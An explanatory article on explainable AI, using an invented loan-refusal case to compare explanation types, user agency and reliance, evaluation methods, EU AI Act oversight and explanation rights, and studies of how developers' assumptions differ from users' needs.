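# Evaluating AI explanations with their users: what people value in them and how to keep people in control of decisions

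## Explanations, users and control over decisions

Explainable AI (XAI) is the area of AI research and design concerned with showing people why a system produced a given output or how it works in general. The need for it grew with "black-box" models such as deep neural networks, which people cannot follow from inputs to result as they can a small decision tree. Organisations use these models in medicine, lending and hiring because they often predict better than simpler ones. The US defence research agency DARPA ran an early programme on the problem. In 2016 researchers introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any model, and many other methods followed.

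Researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, defines it as a description of the model's internal functioning that the system supplies and the user can understand. This is a little narrow for someone making a decision, who may care less about the model's internal functioning than about whether to follow its output. It is more useful to define an explanation as information that a person receives about why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Whether this information leaves the person in charge of the decision is a separate question, as a lending example shows.

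### One refusal, four explanations

A loan officer reviews consumer credit applications with a model that predicts default (failure to repay). The figures in this example are invented. An applicant asks for €15,000 to buy a car. He earns €2,600 a month after tax, pays €820 a month on existing loans and has €4,000 in savings. He missed two payments in the past year and started his present job eight months ago. The model puts his probability of default at 31%. The bank's rule is to refuse above 20%, so the officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse, but she makes the final decision.

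The file also contains a letter from another lender, confirming that a fault in its own payment system caused both missed payments. The model has no input for letters. Without the missed payments, its prediction would have been 18%, and the bank's own rule would have favoured the loan. So the recommendation is wrong, and only someone who reads the file can find out why.

The bank could explain the refusal to the officer in any of these ways:

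| Type of explanation | What the officer sees (invented) |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average applicant: 12%. Missed payments: +11 points. Existing repayments: +7. Short time in job: +3. Savings: −2. This applicant: 31%. |
| Counterfactual | With existing repayments of €300 a month instead of €820, the predicted risk would be 19% and the recommendation would be to approve. |
| Similar cases | Of the five past borrowers most similar to this applicant, two defaulted and three repaid. |
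| Written rationale | "The applicant already spends nearly a third of his income on repayments, has recently missed two payments and is new in his job." |

A feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted formula to the results; the weights are the explanation. SHAP, another common method, starts from the average prediction and divides the gap between that average and this applicant's figure among the inputs, so the points in the table add up to the gap (12 + 11 + 7 + 3 − 2 = 31). The officer learns that the missed payments weigh most, which may help her find the relevant part of the file, but not how far the repayments would have to fall before the recommendation changed. Mangold and colleagues regard LIME as suited mainly to developers, partly because its output contains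 technical terms and mathematical expressions that can hinder end-users.

The counterfactual answers the question that the attribution leaves open. It is a contrastive explanation, meaning that it explains why the system gave this output and not another, and anybody with access to the model can check it by changing the input and running the model again. But many counterfactuals are true at once. "With no missed payments, the predicted risk would be 18%" is as correct as the one in the table. A designer with the applicant in mind would probably choose the version about repayments, since he can pay off a loan but cannot undo a missed payment. The version about missed payments would be far more useful to the officer, because it shows that the disputed entry determines the outcome. Both versions describe only the model, so neither shows whether smaller repayments would really make this man less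 likely to default.

Explanations that show similar cases, called example-based explanations, suit people used to reasoning from precedent. But someone chose which inputs make two borrowers similar, and the officer cannot see that choice. The archive is also skewed because it holds repayment records only for people who got a loan. In this case, the five matches resemble the applicant partly because of a false record.

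The written rationale is the easiest of the four types to read but the hardest to check, because a clerk, a template or a language model could have written it from the application form alone, without any reference to how the model reached 31%. Even fluent text can have very little faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. The other types can be unfaithful too (LIME's formula only approximates the model near one case), but a weighted formula at least comes from running the model.

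### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The choice between the two counterfactuals depended on who would read them. Developers, meaning anyone who builds the model or designs its explanations, mostly want to find faults. If missed payments dominate thousands of attributions, a developer may ask whether the model relies too heavily on them. The user works with the model's output. Here the user is the officer, who wants to know whether to follow the recommendation in a single case. The affected person is the applicant, who may never see the system. He wants to know why the bank refused him, whether it had its facts right, what he could change and how to object.

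Much of the literature sorts people by expertise instead. Mangold and colleagues adopt Mohseni's scheme, which has three groups: AI experts, who design the algorithms; data experts, who use machine learning for analysis, research or decisions; and AI novices, who use AI products in daily life with little or no knowledge of how they work. The loan officer fits badly because she makes decisions with machine learning, as a data expert does, but has roughly a novice's knowledge of it. The affected person has no clear place either, because the scheme sorts people by how they use AI and he may not use it at all.

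From the studies in their review, Mangold and colleagues derive responsible use, acceptance and usability as aims for novices, and good collaboration and task performance as aims for data experts. Acceptance is an odd aim without qualification, because a better explanation harms the applicant if it makes the officer more willing to accept the refusal in this case.

Interests can conflict even when everybody understands the system. In *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, Adenuga and Dodge (2023) imagine a ride-hailing service that lets drivers veto riders. The veto gives drivers control at riders' expense, and some riders may wait longer because of where they live or what their names suggest about their background. Adenuga and Dodge leave open whether such trades are always zero-sum. Similarly, if the bank officer is free to override the model, she can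 approve an applicant it would reject because of a letter in his file, but she can also turn down someone she does not like.

People affected by a decision sometimes put an explanation together themselves. Adenuga and Dodge describe how Shipt, a grocery delivery company, replaced a pay formula its workers could follow with an opaque algorithm. Workers sent screenshots of their pay histories to an outside tool, the Shipt Calculator, which pooled the data and showed them how their pay had changed. No worker could have learned this from one payslip, and a borrower who has been refused a loan is in much the same position.

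### Agency, the sense of agency and reliance

Agency is a person's ability to form a judgment, act on it and change the outcome. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. The two usually go together in ordinary life, which is probably why people so easily confuse them when they talk about software.

Adenuga and Dodge describe agency as a process that runs from forethought to action to observing the action's effects. An explanation informs the forethought. They also say that a person's control depends on whether relevant actions are available, whether those actions affect the outcome, whether the person can predict the effect, and whether the person can trace an outcome back to its cause. A good explanation helps the loan officer predict effects and trace outcomes to their causes, but it cannot give her a way to override the system if the bank hasn't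 built one, or ensure that her override changes the outcome.

Suppose the button exists and works. For each of 200 applications, the officer opens the file, reads the explanation, finds that it makes sense and clicks "confirm". She confirms all 200 recommendations, including the refusal with the letter. If asked, she would sincerely say she was in control, because she took her time and could have clicked the other button. But she never formed a judgment of her own, and all 200 outcomes would have been the same without her.

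The gap can also arise after she acts. Suppose a head-office team restores the model's recommendation every time she overrides it, and does not tell her. She has judged and acted, but the decision stays the same. Adenuga and Dodge use the term illusory agency for controls that appear to respond but have no effect on the underlying algorithm. Their everyday examples are pedestrian-crossing buttons and the door-close buttons in lifts. They cite a social media experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were more satisfied when controls were present, whether or not the controls did anything. They would allow such controls only as a supplement to real ones and only where little is at stake, which is hardly the case for a loan decision.

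This makes questionnaires a weak measure. Adenuga and Dodge point out that self-reports capture only the agency users perceive, and they know of no direct measure of actual agency. Behaviour is closer evidence, and it is usually studied as reliance, meaning what people do with a system's advice. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, as the officer does when she confirms the refusal despite the letter. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, for instance by lending to someone whom the model correctly marks as unable to repay. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

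A loan officer can rely on a model appropriately without exercising agency. If she clicks "confirm" without reading, her reliance is appropriate whenever the model is right, and on those files she can't be distinguished from a careful colleague. The difference shows only when the model is wrong. Those cases are hard to collect in a working bank because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default, so many wrong refusals go undetected. Experimenters avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes or by planting errors, and they have formulas for scoring the results.

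### Three levels of evaluation

How close a test comes to the real decision depends on who takes part and what they do. The standard classification comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. Mangold and colleagues build on it, as does *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022).

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. For the loan model, a researcher might neutralise the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and check whether this changes the prediction more than neutralising low-ranked inputs does. This is a sensible way to examine faithfulness and takes few resources. Rong and colleagues warn, however, that different automatic measures are hard to compare with one another and that nothing guarantees they reflect what people prefer.

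Human-grounded evaluation uses laypeople and simplified tasks. The researcher might recruit volunteers online, show them invented applications with explanations, and ask them what the model will predict for the next one. This is a proxy task, an artificial test that stands in for the real decision. Most of the officer's job is deciding whether the model is right, and a volunteer can become good at predicting the model's output without ever having to do that.

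In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real work. For example, loan officers assess actual files in the bank's own software, under the usual time pressure. This is the most expensive level of evaluation, and the people it needs are busy. It is also the only level at which the letter in the file could affect the decision, because someone designing a simplified task would include the letter only if they already knew that such letters matter.

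Testing explanations with real users does not make the levels below it unnecessary. Officers cannot see inside the model, so they cannot tell when a plausible explanation misdescribes it, and someone has to test for that separately.

Rong and colleagues report that only about 20% of projects evaluating explanations involve people. Mangold and colleagues cite an earlier review of 62 studies in which 97% acknowledged that users need explanations, but 41% included no evaluation with users. Rong and colleagues sorted 97 papers with user studies into four groups by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, and how well the person and the AI perform together. Only the last group addresses the quality of the decision, and even there an accurate model can produce a good joint score while the person contributes nothing. According to Mangold and colleagues, Doshi-Velez and Kim advised measuring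 what people do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

### What EU law requires, and from when

For a bank in the European Union, some of this is a legal matter, because the EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and the loan model is one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes the example of a credit score "intended to support the decision-making on a consumer credit or a mortgage", so a system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The Commission excludes tools that only help applicants prepare, including ones that show how particular answers might affect the chance of approval, as long as they play no part in the scoring. A stand-alone counterfactual tool for applicants could be excluded on this basis.

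Article 14 covers human oversight, which in this case is the officer's job. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the firm that supplies the system) must deliver it in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. This is a modest standard, because an officer can be aware of automation bias and still confirm 200 recommendations out of 200. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the bank, which the Act calls the deployer, controls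 caseloads and targets.

Article 86, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people such as applicants the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The wording does not require a feature attribution, and a table of percentage points would probably not satisfy it without a good deal of added prose. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, it is therefore likely to have limited practical effect beside the similar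 right in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law.

The two articles no longer share a starting date. Both were due to apply to a system like this one from 2 August 2026. In June 2026, EU legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 14, in Section 2, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the amended text, reproduced on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium (2025) gave the same date in a consumer manual written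 before the change.

It is less certain whether the refused applicant can use the right today. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so they also start in December 2027. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that legislators postponed Chapter III but not Article 86. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, Article 111 could keep a private bank's existing loan model outside both articles as long as the bank doesn't significantly change its design.

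## Checking developers' assumptions against users' needs

Under the AI Act, a bank may owe a refused applicant a "clear and meaningful" explanation, but the Act contains no instructions for writing one. The job often falls to developers, who know the model well but may never have watched a loan officer work, so they have to guess what the officer needs.

Several studies have examined guesses of this kind. Three of them compared users and technically trained people directly by showing both groups the same material. The others observed only one group. One of these looks most closely at what developers produce, and it also tested whether a written rule improves it.

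### Six policy texts and an eye-screening tool

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, gave 124 graduate students a realistic design task that took about eight hours. The students were taking a course on building machine-learning software, and most people on the course already had some data science experience. The task concerned an imaginary low-cost device that screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or volunteer would photograph the eye at a mobile clinic or in the patient's home, and a model would grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The students received a trained model and a public set of eye images. They had to write a general description of the system, like one in a handbook, and an explanation of a single result.

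Each student also received one of six policy texts at random. The short version was one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, calling for plain-language documentation and "clear, timely, and accessible" explanations. The long version added a list of requirements, such as evidence of accuracy, the system's limits, a way to report harm, and language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Both versions came in three forms. One gave the policy's purpose as collaboration between people and AI, one gave it as the dignity of individuals, and one gave no purpose.

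At least nominally, 81% of the students aimed their explanations at medical professionals, and 98% supplied an eye image highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. Yet Nahar and colleagues judged only about 2% of the explanations clear to end users. Many of the highlighted images came with no explanation of what the highlights meant. The general explanations often contained confusion matrices (tables of right and wrong predictions for each grade) and kappa scores, a measure of agreement that few nurses would recognise. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a bare list of numbers.

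The wording of the policy had little effect on what students wrote. They reported the model's accuracy whether or not their text called for it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible for the system, although all six texts called for that. The stated purpose made no detectable difference. Nahar and colleagues conclude that the students largely wrote what they understood and found intuitive.

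Students may have ignored the policy because it did not affect their marks, so the researchers ran a second experiment the next semester with 70 other students. Everyone got the long list of requirements, wrote the handbook for nurses and the handout for patients, and was marked on compliance. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but the explanations were hardly clearer. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment required machine-learning expertise, compared with 86% in the second. One chart in the second experiment attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973", one of the model's internal quantities. The only fault that became significantly less common was a failure to consider how people would use the device. That improvement appeared mainly in the handbooks, where the marking scheme required students to write about harms and how to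 report them. The comparison is imperfect because the students came from different semesters and the second group did not choose their own readers.

A few students wrote handouts that a patient could use. One named the disease, described in one sentence what it does to the eye, and ended with "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." The clinicians the team had consulted would have given the patient little beyond the result, the next step and a number to call. Even the good handouts contained more than that, such as instructions for reading the highlighted image.

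The main weakness of the study is that no patient or nurse read any of the explanations. The researchers judged clarity themselves, so strictly speaking the study compares students' assumptions about patients with the researchers' own. The researchers had interviewed patients, clinicians and regulators and attended diabetes conferences, but they acknowledge that their background may have made them harsher than ordinary readers. Two raters agreed closely on the quality of a sample of 40 explanations, but this doesn't show that patients would judge them the same way. For reading level, the team used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which depends on the length of sentences and words. A handout could therefore lose marks just for naming "diabetic retinopathy", which has nine syllables.

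The 2% figure is therefore uncertain, though patients are very unlikely to have wanted the pixel values. The finding about policy is more reliable because it compares groups that the same people judged by the same standard. Nobody in either experiment could talk to a nurse or show a draft to a patient, so the results show how well developers do when they have to guess what users need, and that a written demand for clarity does not improve their guesses much. The experiments did not test how much talking to a nurse for an hour would have helped.

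### Studies that compare both groups directly

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, included users from a neurological intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich. Developers and clinicians there were designing a system to predict delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a haemorrhage. Only four of the study's 112 participants were developers, and 95 answered a survey that went only to clinicians. The findings about differences between the two groups come from 11 interviews and a focus group of six.

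The developers believed that clinicians had to understand what the model was doing, so the screen included a heatmap of Shapley values, which SHAP calculates, for each blood measurement over time. A senior physician found the overall risk score and the admission data sensible, but said of the heatmap, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know whether the results made clinical sense. For example, if the risk was high on 30 November, what did the team do that day, and did the patient go on to develop the condition? Bienefeld and colleagues describe this as a conflict between model interpretability, which the developers wanted, and clinical plausibility.

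They also found that developers treated the data as the most reliable source, while clinicians wanted to combine it with what they saw at the bedside, such as a patient who could no longer move an arm. Developers hoped the model would find unknown patterns, while clinicians trusted it when it agreed with established medicine.

Siding with users on every point would be a mistake. One physician saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the predicted risk, knew of no such link and wondered whether it was a chance correlation. The question was fair, because the model had learned from only 143 patients. Another physician, faced with a similar case, pointed out that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker. An explanation that showed only what doctors already believed would have pleased both physicians but hidden the question of whether such links were real.

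Users can also ask for something the model cannot provide. The physician who disliked the heatmap wanted to know whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull. The model had learned correlations, so changing a value on the screen would change the score without showing what would happen to the patient. The same limit applies to the counterfactual about the loan applicant's repayments. Developers are more likely than doctors or loan officers to know about this problem, which is a good reason to involve both developers and users.

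Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared larger groups on a more artificial task. One group was 96 undergraduates on an AI course, and the other was 83 online crowd workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. The first gave reasons in ordinary language. The second announced each move ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were Q-values, a learning algorithm's estimates of how good each available action is. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed, and explained their rankings.

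AI students and people without an AI background both liked the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. People without an AI background had about twice the odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that only announced its moves, while the AI students had about twice the odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that showed numbers. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet rated the robot that showed them as more intelligent. Many also thought the numbers would help them debug it. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. But the numbers were Q-values, which show only that the algorithm prefers one action to another, not why.

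Some crowd workers also had misplaced faith in the numbers, but for nearly the opposite reason. They could not follow the numbers and took this as a sign of higher intelligence. Developers therefore can't count on complaints to reveal a bad guess about what users need, because a column of figures could reassure the developer and impress the user without informing either of them.

However, the groups were only stand-ins for developers and users. Most of the undergraduates on an AI course were not yet developers, though they may become so, and the crowd workers had no stake in what the robots did. No participant designed an explanation, so the study shows how technical training affects people's reactions to explanations, but not how far those reactions shape what they build.

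Only one of the three studies asked both groups to rate the same criteria. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience. Each person rated the importance of 12 properties of an explanation for several tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan assessment, while the crowd workers considered only a personal investment tool.

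Crowd workers and experts agreed on much, including that explanations should above all be faithful to the model. They disagreed most clearly about personalisation, which means tailoring an explanation to the reader's needs and preferences. Crowd workers rated it 3.88 on average and experts 3.14. Part of the gap exists because only experts rated a task about improving the model, where they thought personalisation hardly mattered. Without that task, the experts' average rises only to about 3.2. The groups also differed on interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions. For deciding whether to follow the AI's advice, experts ranked it first of the 12 properties and crowd workers ranked it seventh.

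Liao and colleagues suggest that experts may picture a user who keeps asking questions until she gets what she needs, while users may prefer the system to provide it without being asked. They also warn that the two groups may have understood the terms differently. Of the 35 experts, 32 were researchers, whose opinions may not match those of a bank's developers. Still, the study is a useful corrective to the other two because it suggests that technical people get some things right about users, so there is little point in asking a loan officer whether she wants truthful explanations.

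### What four engineers asked for

Some studies consulted only users. Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon for about 15 minutes each. They asked about software that predicts a product's properties, such as the thickness of a thin film, from machine data, so that staff need not measure them. Researchers in this field commonly explain such predictions with attribution scores from SHAP, but none of the engineers expressed a need for attribution scores. The engineers wanted to know why a prediction had gone wrong and where to look for the error. They also wanted the system to recognise events that change how a machine behaves, such as maintenance.

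The four engineers' needs seemed to vary with their jobs. The two who kept production running cared most about locating faults, while the two who developed new processes wanted to know how confident the system was and what would happen if they changed a setting. With two people in each role, this could easily be a difference between individuals. The engineers also used AI little in their daily work, and the interviewers did not ask them to compare types of explanation, so they may have failed to ask for attribution scores simply because they had never seen any. Mević and Krivić call the study exploratory. It gives designers in similar factories good hypotheses, but no developers took part, so the mismatch they report is between what four engineers wanted and the methods in the literature.

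### Why the gap arises

Apart from the policy texts and the marks, these studies did not vary possible causes of the gap to see whether it changed. The causes below are inferred from what developers did and what they told interviewers.

Developers' choice of explanation depends partly on the software available to them. With free libraries, they can produce LIME, SHAP and similar explanations in a few lines of code, but no comparable package produces advice for a patient on what to do next. In the first eye-screening experiment, 63% of the students made their highlights with Anchors, a method that finds parts of an image sufficient to produce the model's prediction, and most of the rest used LIME or SHAP. This was partly because the course had taught LIME and Anchors, but developers at work also learn from courses and tutorials. The libraries for these methods require only a model and an input,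 so a developer can produce an explanation without thinking about who will read it.

Developers' debugging habits are another likely cause. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models and repeatedly mentioned difficulty communicating with non-technical people. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes the related point that developers often prefer low-level numerical formats because these help with debugging, while the people a decision affects need ordinary language or counterfactuals. A developer who sees a strange attribution can inspect the training data, change the model and run it again. The loan officer can do none of this, so the same attribution gives her much less to act on.

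In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), a study based on 42 interviews, practitioners reported that people without machine-learning knowledge struggle with explainability tools because interpreting the output takes technical skill. Only one interviewee used such techniques in a live product to make it more trustworthy. Several distrusted the tools because the explanations did not always make sense. One preferred a simpler model for an application that faced regulation.

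Many developers of explainable AI tend to design for people like themselves, according to Ehsan and colleagues. Nahar and colleagues compare their students to inexperienced writers, who write for themselves rather than for a reader. After eight hours of working with a confusion matrix, a developer no longer sees it as jargon. Some students noticed the problem but could not solve it, and a few thought solving it was not their job. One objected that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation". This objection is about the division of labour, and it is reasonable if the employer has provided neither time nor training.

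Developers might overcome all these habits if they received complaints about bad explanations, but many have no way to tell good explanations from bad ones. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, in which 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Almost a quarter either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, about three-quarters said that explanation methods had helped them. The sample is small and may have attracted enthusiasts, but the combination is plausible, because a developer who cannot check an explanation will probably keep the first one that looks right.

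Stricter policy wording does little to address any of these causes. Nahar and colleagues recommend, among other things, that students test their explanations on an end user, or at least on a chatbot playing that role. A chatbot might catch jargon, but its simulation of a nurse, for example, would rely on assumptions about nurses that someone would also have to check.

### Writing assumptions down so that users can refute them

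A team can check its assumptions about users before it builds anything. It writes down each assumption, the observation that would show it to be false, and a way to look for that observation among real users. The team has to choose that observation before the sessions with users, because if it chooses afterwards, it will interpret almost everything the users did as support for the design.

An assumption has to be specific enough to check. "Officers want to understand the model" is too vague, because it fits nearly anything an officer might do. "Before deciding, officers want to know which inputs raised the risk most" is better, because someone can observe whether officers look for that information before they decide.

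Watching users is also safer than asking them which explanations they want. *Identifying Explanation Needs: Towards a Catalog of User-based Indicators* (2025) reports that people tend to accept a particular explanation when it is offered, because accepting appears to have no downside. Open questions avoid that problem but require people to imagine what they might have wanted. A concrete task leaves them less to imagine. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), participants worked with tables of use cases, which describe what a user does with a piece of software, and each identified about twelve needs for explanation in some 45 minutes. In earlier work that the paper uses for comparison, focus groups produced about five needs per person in 54 minutes, and interviews about twelve in 34 minutes. The studies are not strictly comparable, and a count does not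 show which needs matter, but the figures give a bank little reason to prefer a focus group to going through a stack of files with one officer at a time.

For the loan model, the team's list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Observation that would refute it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding, the officer wants to know which inputs raised the risk most. | She usually decides without looking at the attribution, or looks at it and then asks for something else. | Give her ten old files with the attribution behind a button. Note what she looks for, and in what order. |
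| She reads "Missed payments: +11 points" correctly. | She expects the risk to be exactly 11 points lower without the missed payments. | Ask her what the model would predict if he had paid on time. |
| The model's inputs cover everything that matters to the decision. | She disagrees with the model because of a document it does not receive. | Ask her to bring files on which she overrode the model, and to show why. |
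| She has time to read the explanation. | On a normal day she closes it within seconds. | Sit beside her for a morning. |
| The applicant can use advice about reducing his repayments. | Applicants cannot repay early, or want to correct an error first. | Show the draft letter to people whom the bank recently refused. |

The second assumption is easy for a developer to miss. An officer who subtracts 11 from 31 gets 20%, but the model's prediction without the missed payments is 18%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP averages the effect of an input over many combinations of the other inputs, whereas the counterfactual changes one input and keeps this applicant's other details the same. Here the difference is harmless, because the bank refuses only above 20%. For another applicant, a difference of two points could cross that limit.

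The assumptions also need different amounts of evidence. The third covers everything that matters, so one letter from another lender is enough to refute it. The first is about what officers usually do, so testing it requires several officers and a threshold set in advance. For example, the team might agree to remove the attribution from the main screen if officers open it in fewer than three files out of ten. The old files should include some on which the model was wrong, or the officers will have little reason to look beyond its recommendation.

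Suppose two of five officers bring files containing letters like the one in this case. The developers cannot fix that by wording the attribution more clearly, because the missing fact was never among the model's inputs. They could put a link to the applicant's correspondence beside the entry for missed payments, along with the model's prediction of 18% without the missed payments. Someone looking only at the model's inputs is unlikely to think of adding that link.

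Checking the last assumption requires asking refused applicants. Officers may have firm views about what these applicants want, but those views are also guesses, and the applicants are not there to correct them. This applicant would probably want the bank to read the other lender's letter before he considered paying off a loan.

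## Finding out what users value in an explanation

To learn which explanations people value, researchers show them several and ask for their judgment. Watching a loan officer work shows which information she looks for, but she can react only to the explanation on her screen, and she might value a different one more.

In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) designed a general study of what users value in explanations, drawing on social-science research into how people construct them. The 164 participants evaluated contrastive explanations from representative methods. Concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive for what participants appreciated.

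### Concreteness, coherence and relevance

Researchers do not use the terms "concrete", "coherent" and "relevant" uniformly. In the ordinary sense, an explanation is concrete if it names particular facts and amounts instead of general categories. *Capturing Users' Reality* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2021) defines a coherent explanation as one that relates to what its reader already believes. Under this definition, a coherent counterfactual must describe a realistic situation and name a change that suits the actual case, usually a small and feasible one. The paper's example of an unrealistic situation is a teenage loan applicant who has already held a full-time job for ten years. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) defines relevance as whether an explanation provides insights that help someone perform their task better.

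For the refused car loan, the differences might look like this:

| Quality | An explanation that has it (invented) | An explanation that lacks it (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | "Without the two missed payments in the past year, the recommendation would be to approve." | "With a better payment record, the recommendation would be to approve." |
| Coherence | "With existing repayments of €300 a month instead of €820, the recommendation would be to approve." | "With savings of €60,000 instead of €4,000, the recommendation would be to approve." |
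| Relevance to the officer | "Without the two missed payments, the predicted risk would be 18% instead of 31%." | "With existing repayments of €300 a month, the predicted risk would be 19% instead of 31%." |

The sentence about savings is concrete and may be true of the model, but it is not coherent, because a man with €60,000 in the bank is unlikely to borrow €15,000 for a car. The sentence about repayments is concrete and coherent, but it is more relevant to the applicant than to the officer. A team therefore has to decide who the reader is before it can score relevance.

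Coherence is the riskiest of the three qualities to aim for. An officer who believes that missed payments predict default will find the refusal coherent, although it rests on a false record. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, repeats the warning that coherence and correctness need separate tests. The Zurich physician who doubted the link between white blood cells and risk was judging coherence, which could not show whether the link was real.

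Developers can build coherence into the software that searches for counterfactuals. In their 2021 paper, Förster and colleagues give every candidate a score:

O(x′) = α · T_density(x′) + μ · T_distance(x′, x)

Here x is the actual application and x′ is an imagined one that the model would approve. The density term penalises combinations of values that are rare among real applicants, and the distance term penalises large changes. The weights α and μ set the balance between them, and the software looks for the x′ with the lowest score. Both terms would penalise the €60,000 counterfactual heavily. Results from a test with people suggested that participants found the method's explanations coherent. "Typical" here means typical of the data, so an applicant with an unusual life may get a counterfactual that seems realistic for other applicants but not for him. The method can reduce this problem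 by accepting outside knowledge about which changes are feasible.

### What researchers have chosen to measure

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers containing 77 user studies and found 30 "components" of a meaningful explanation. Eleven describe the explanation as the user experiences it, such as whether it is understandable, actionable or compact. Seventeen describe what it adds to working with the AI system, such as whether the user trusts the system more or feels more confident in the decision. Only two, task performance and the discovery of new insights, concern results.

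The 30 components are what researchers chose to measure, so the list doesn't establish what users value. Trust in the system appears in 46 of the 77 studies, understanding of the system in 31, satisfaction with the explanation in 22 and task performance in 20. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms included words such as "trust" and "understandable", which probably inflated the two highest counts. In 33 of the studies, the participants were laypeople who were not the system's intended users. One component is whether the system seems controllable, which is closer to users' sense of agency than to their actual agency.

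The list does not include concreteness, coherence or relevance by name, but "typical", "useful" and "actionable" overlap with them. The lack of a shared vocabulary makes it hard to combine results. Only 19 of the 73 papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the set. *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers* (2026), from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, describes a newer review of 107 experimental user studies. The review starts from a similar problem: it is still unclear how explanations, users' perceptions and real-world outcomes are connected.

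### Which preferences hold across tasks

The most direct evidence on concreteness in lending comes from *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021). The study used choice-based conjoint analysis, a method from marketing in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several attributes at once, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute contributes to their choices. Here people chose between pairs of explanations. The two explanations in every pair differed in format (a counterfactual or a ranking of the most important inputs), number of inputs (three or six) and concreteness (specific inputs or broader categories).

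In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of online adverts and refused loans. The second had 960 respondents and covered granted and refused loans for either a laptop or a house. People preferred specific inputs in every loan condition, but for adverts they preferred broader categories, such as "sports websites" instead of a particular basketball site. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people think in detail about a loan they have already applied for, and more abstractly about something they may never buy. Another possible reason is that a list of the exact sites someone has visited feels intrusive. Specific inputs are a good default for explaining loan decisions, but they don't suit every explanation.

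The respondents chose on behalf of an imaginary consumer and had not been refused anything themselves. Ramon and colleagues expect people's own tastes to influence such answers, but acknowledge that choosing for someone else is a limitation.

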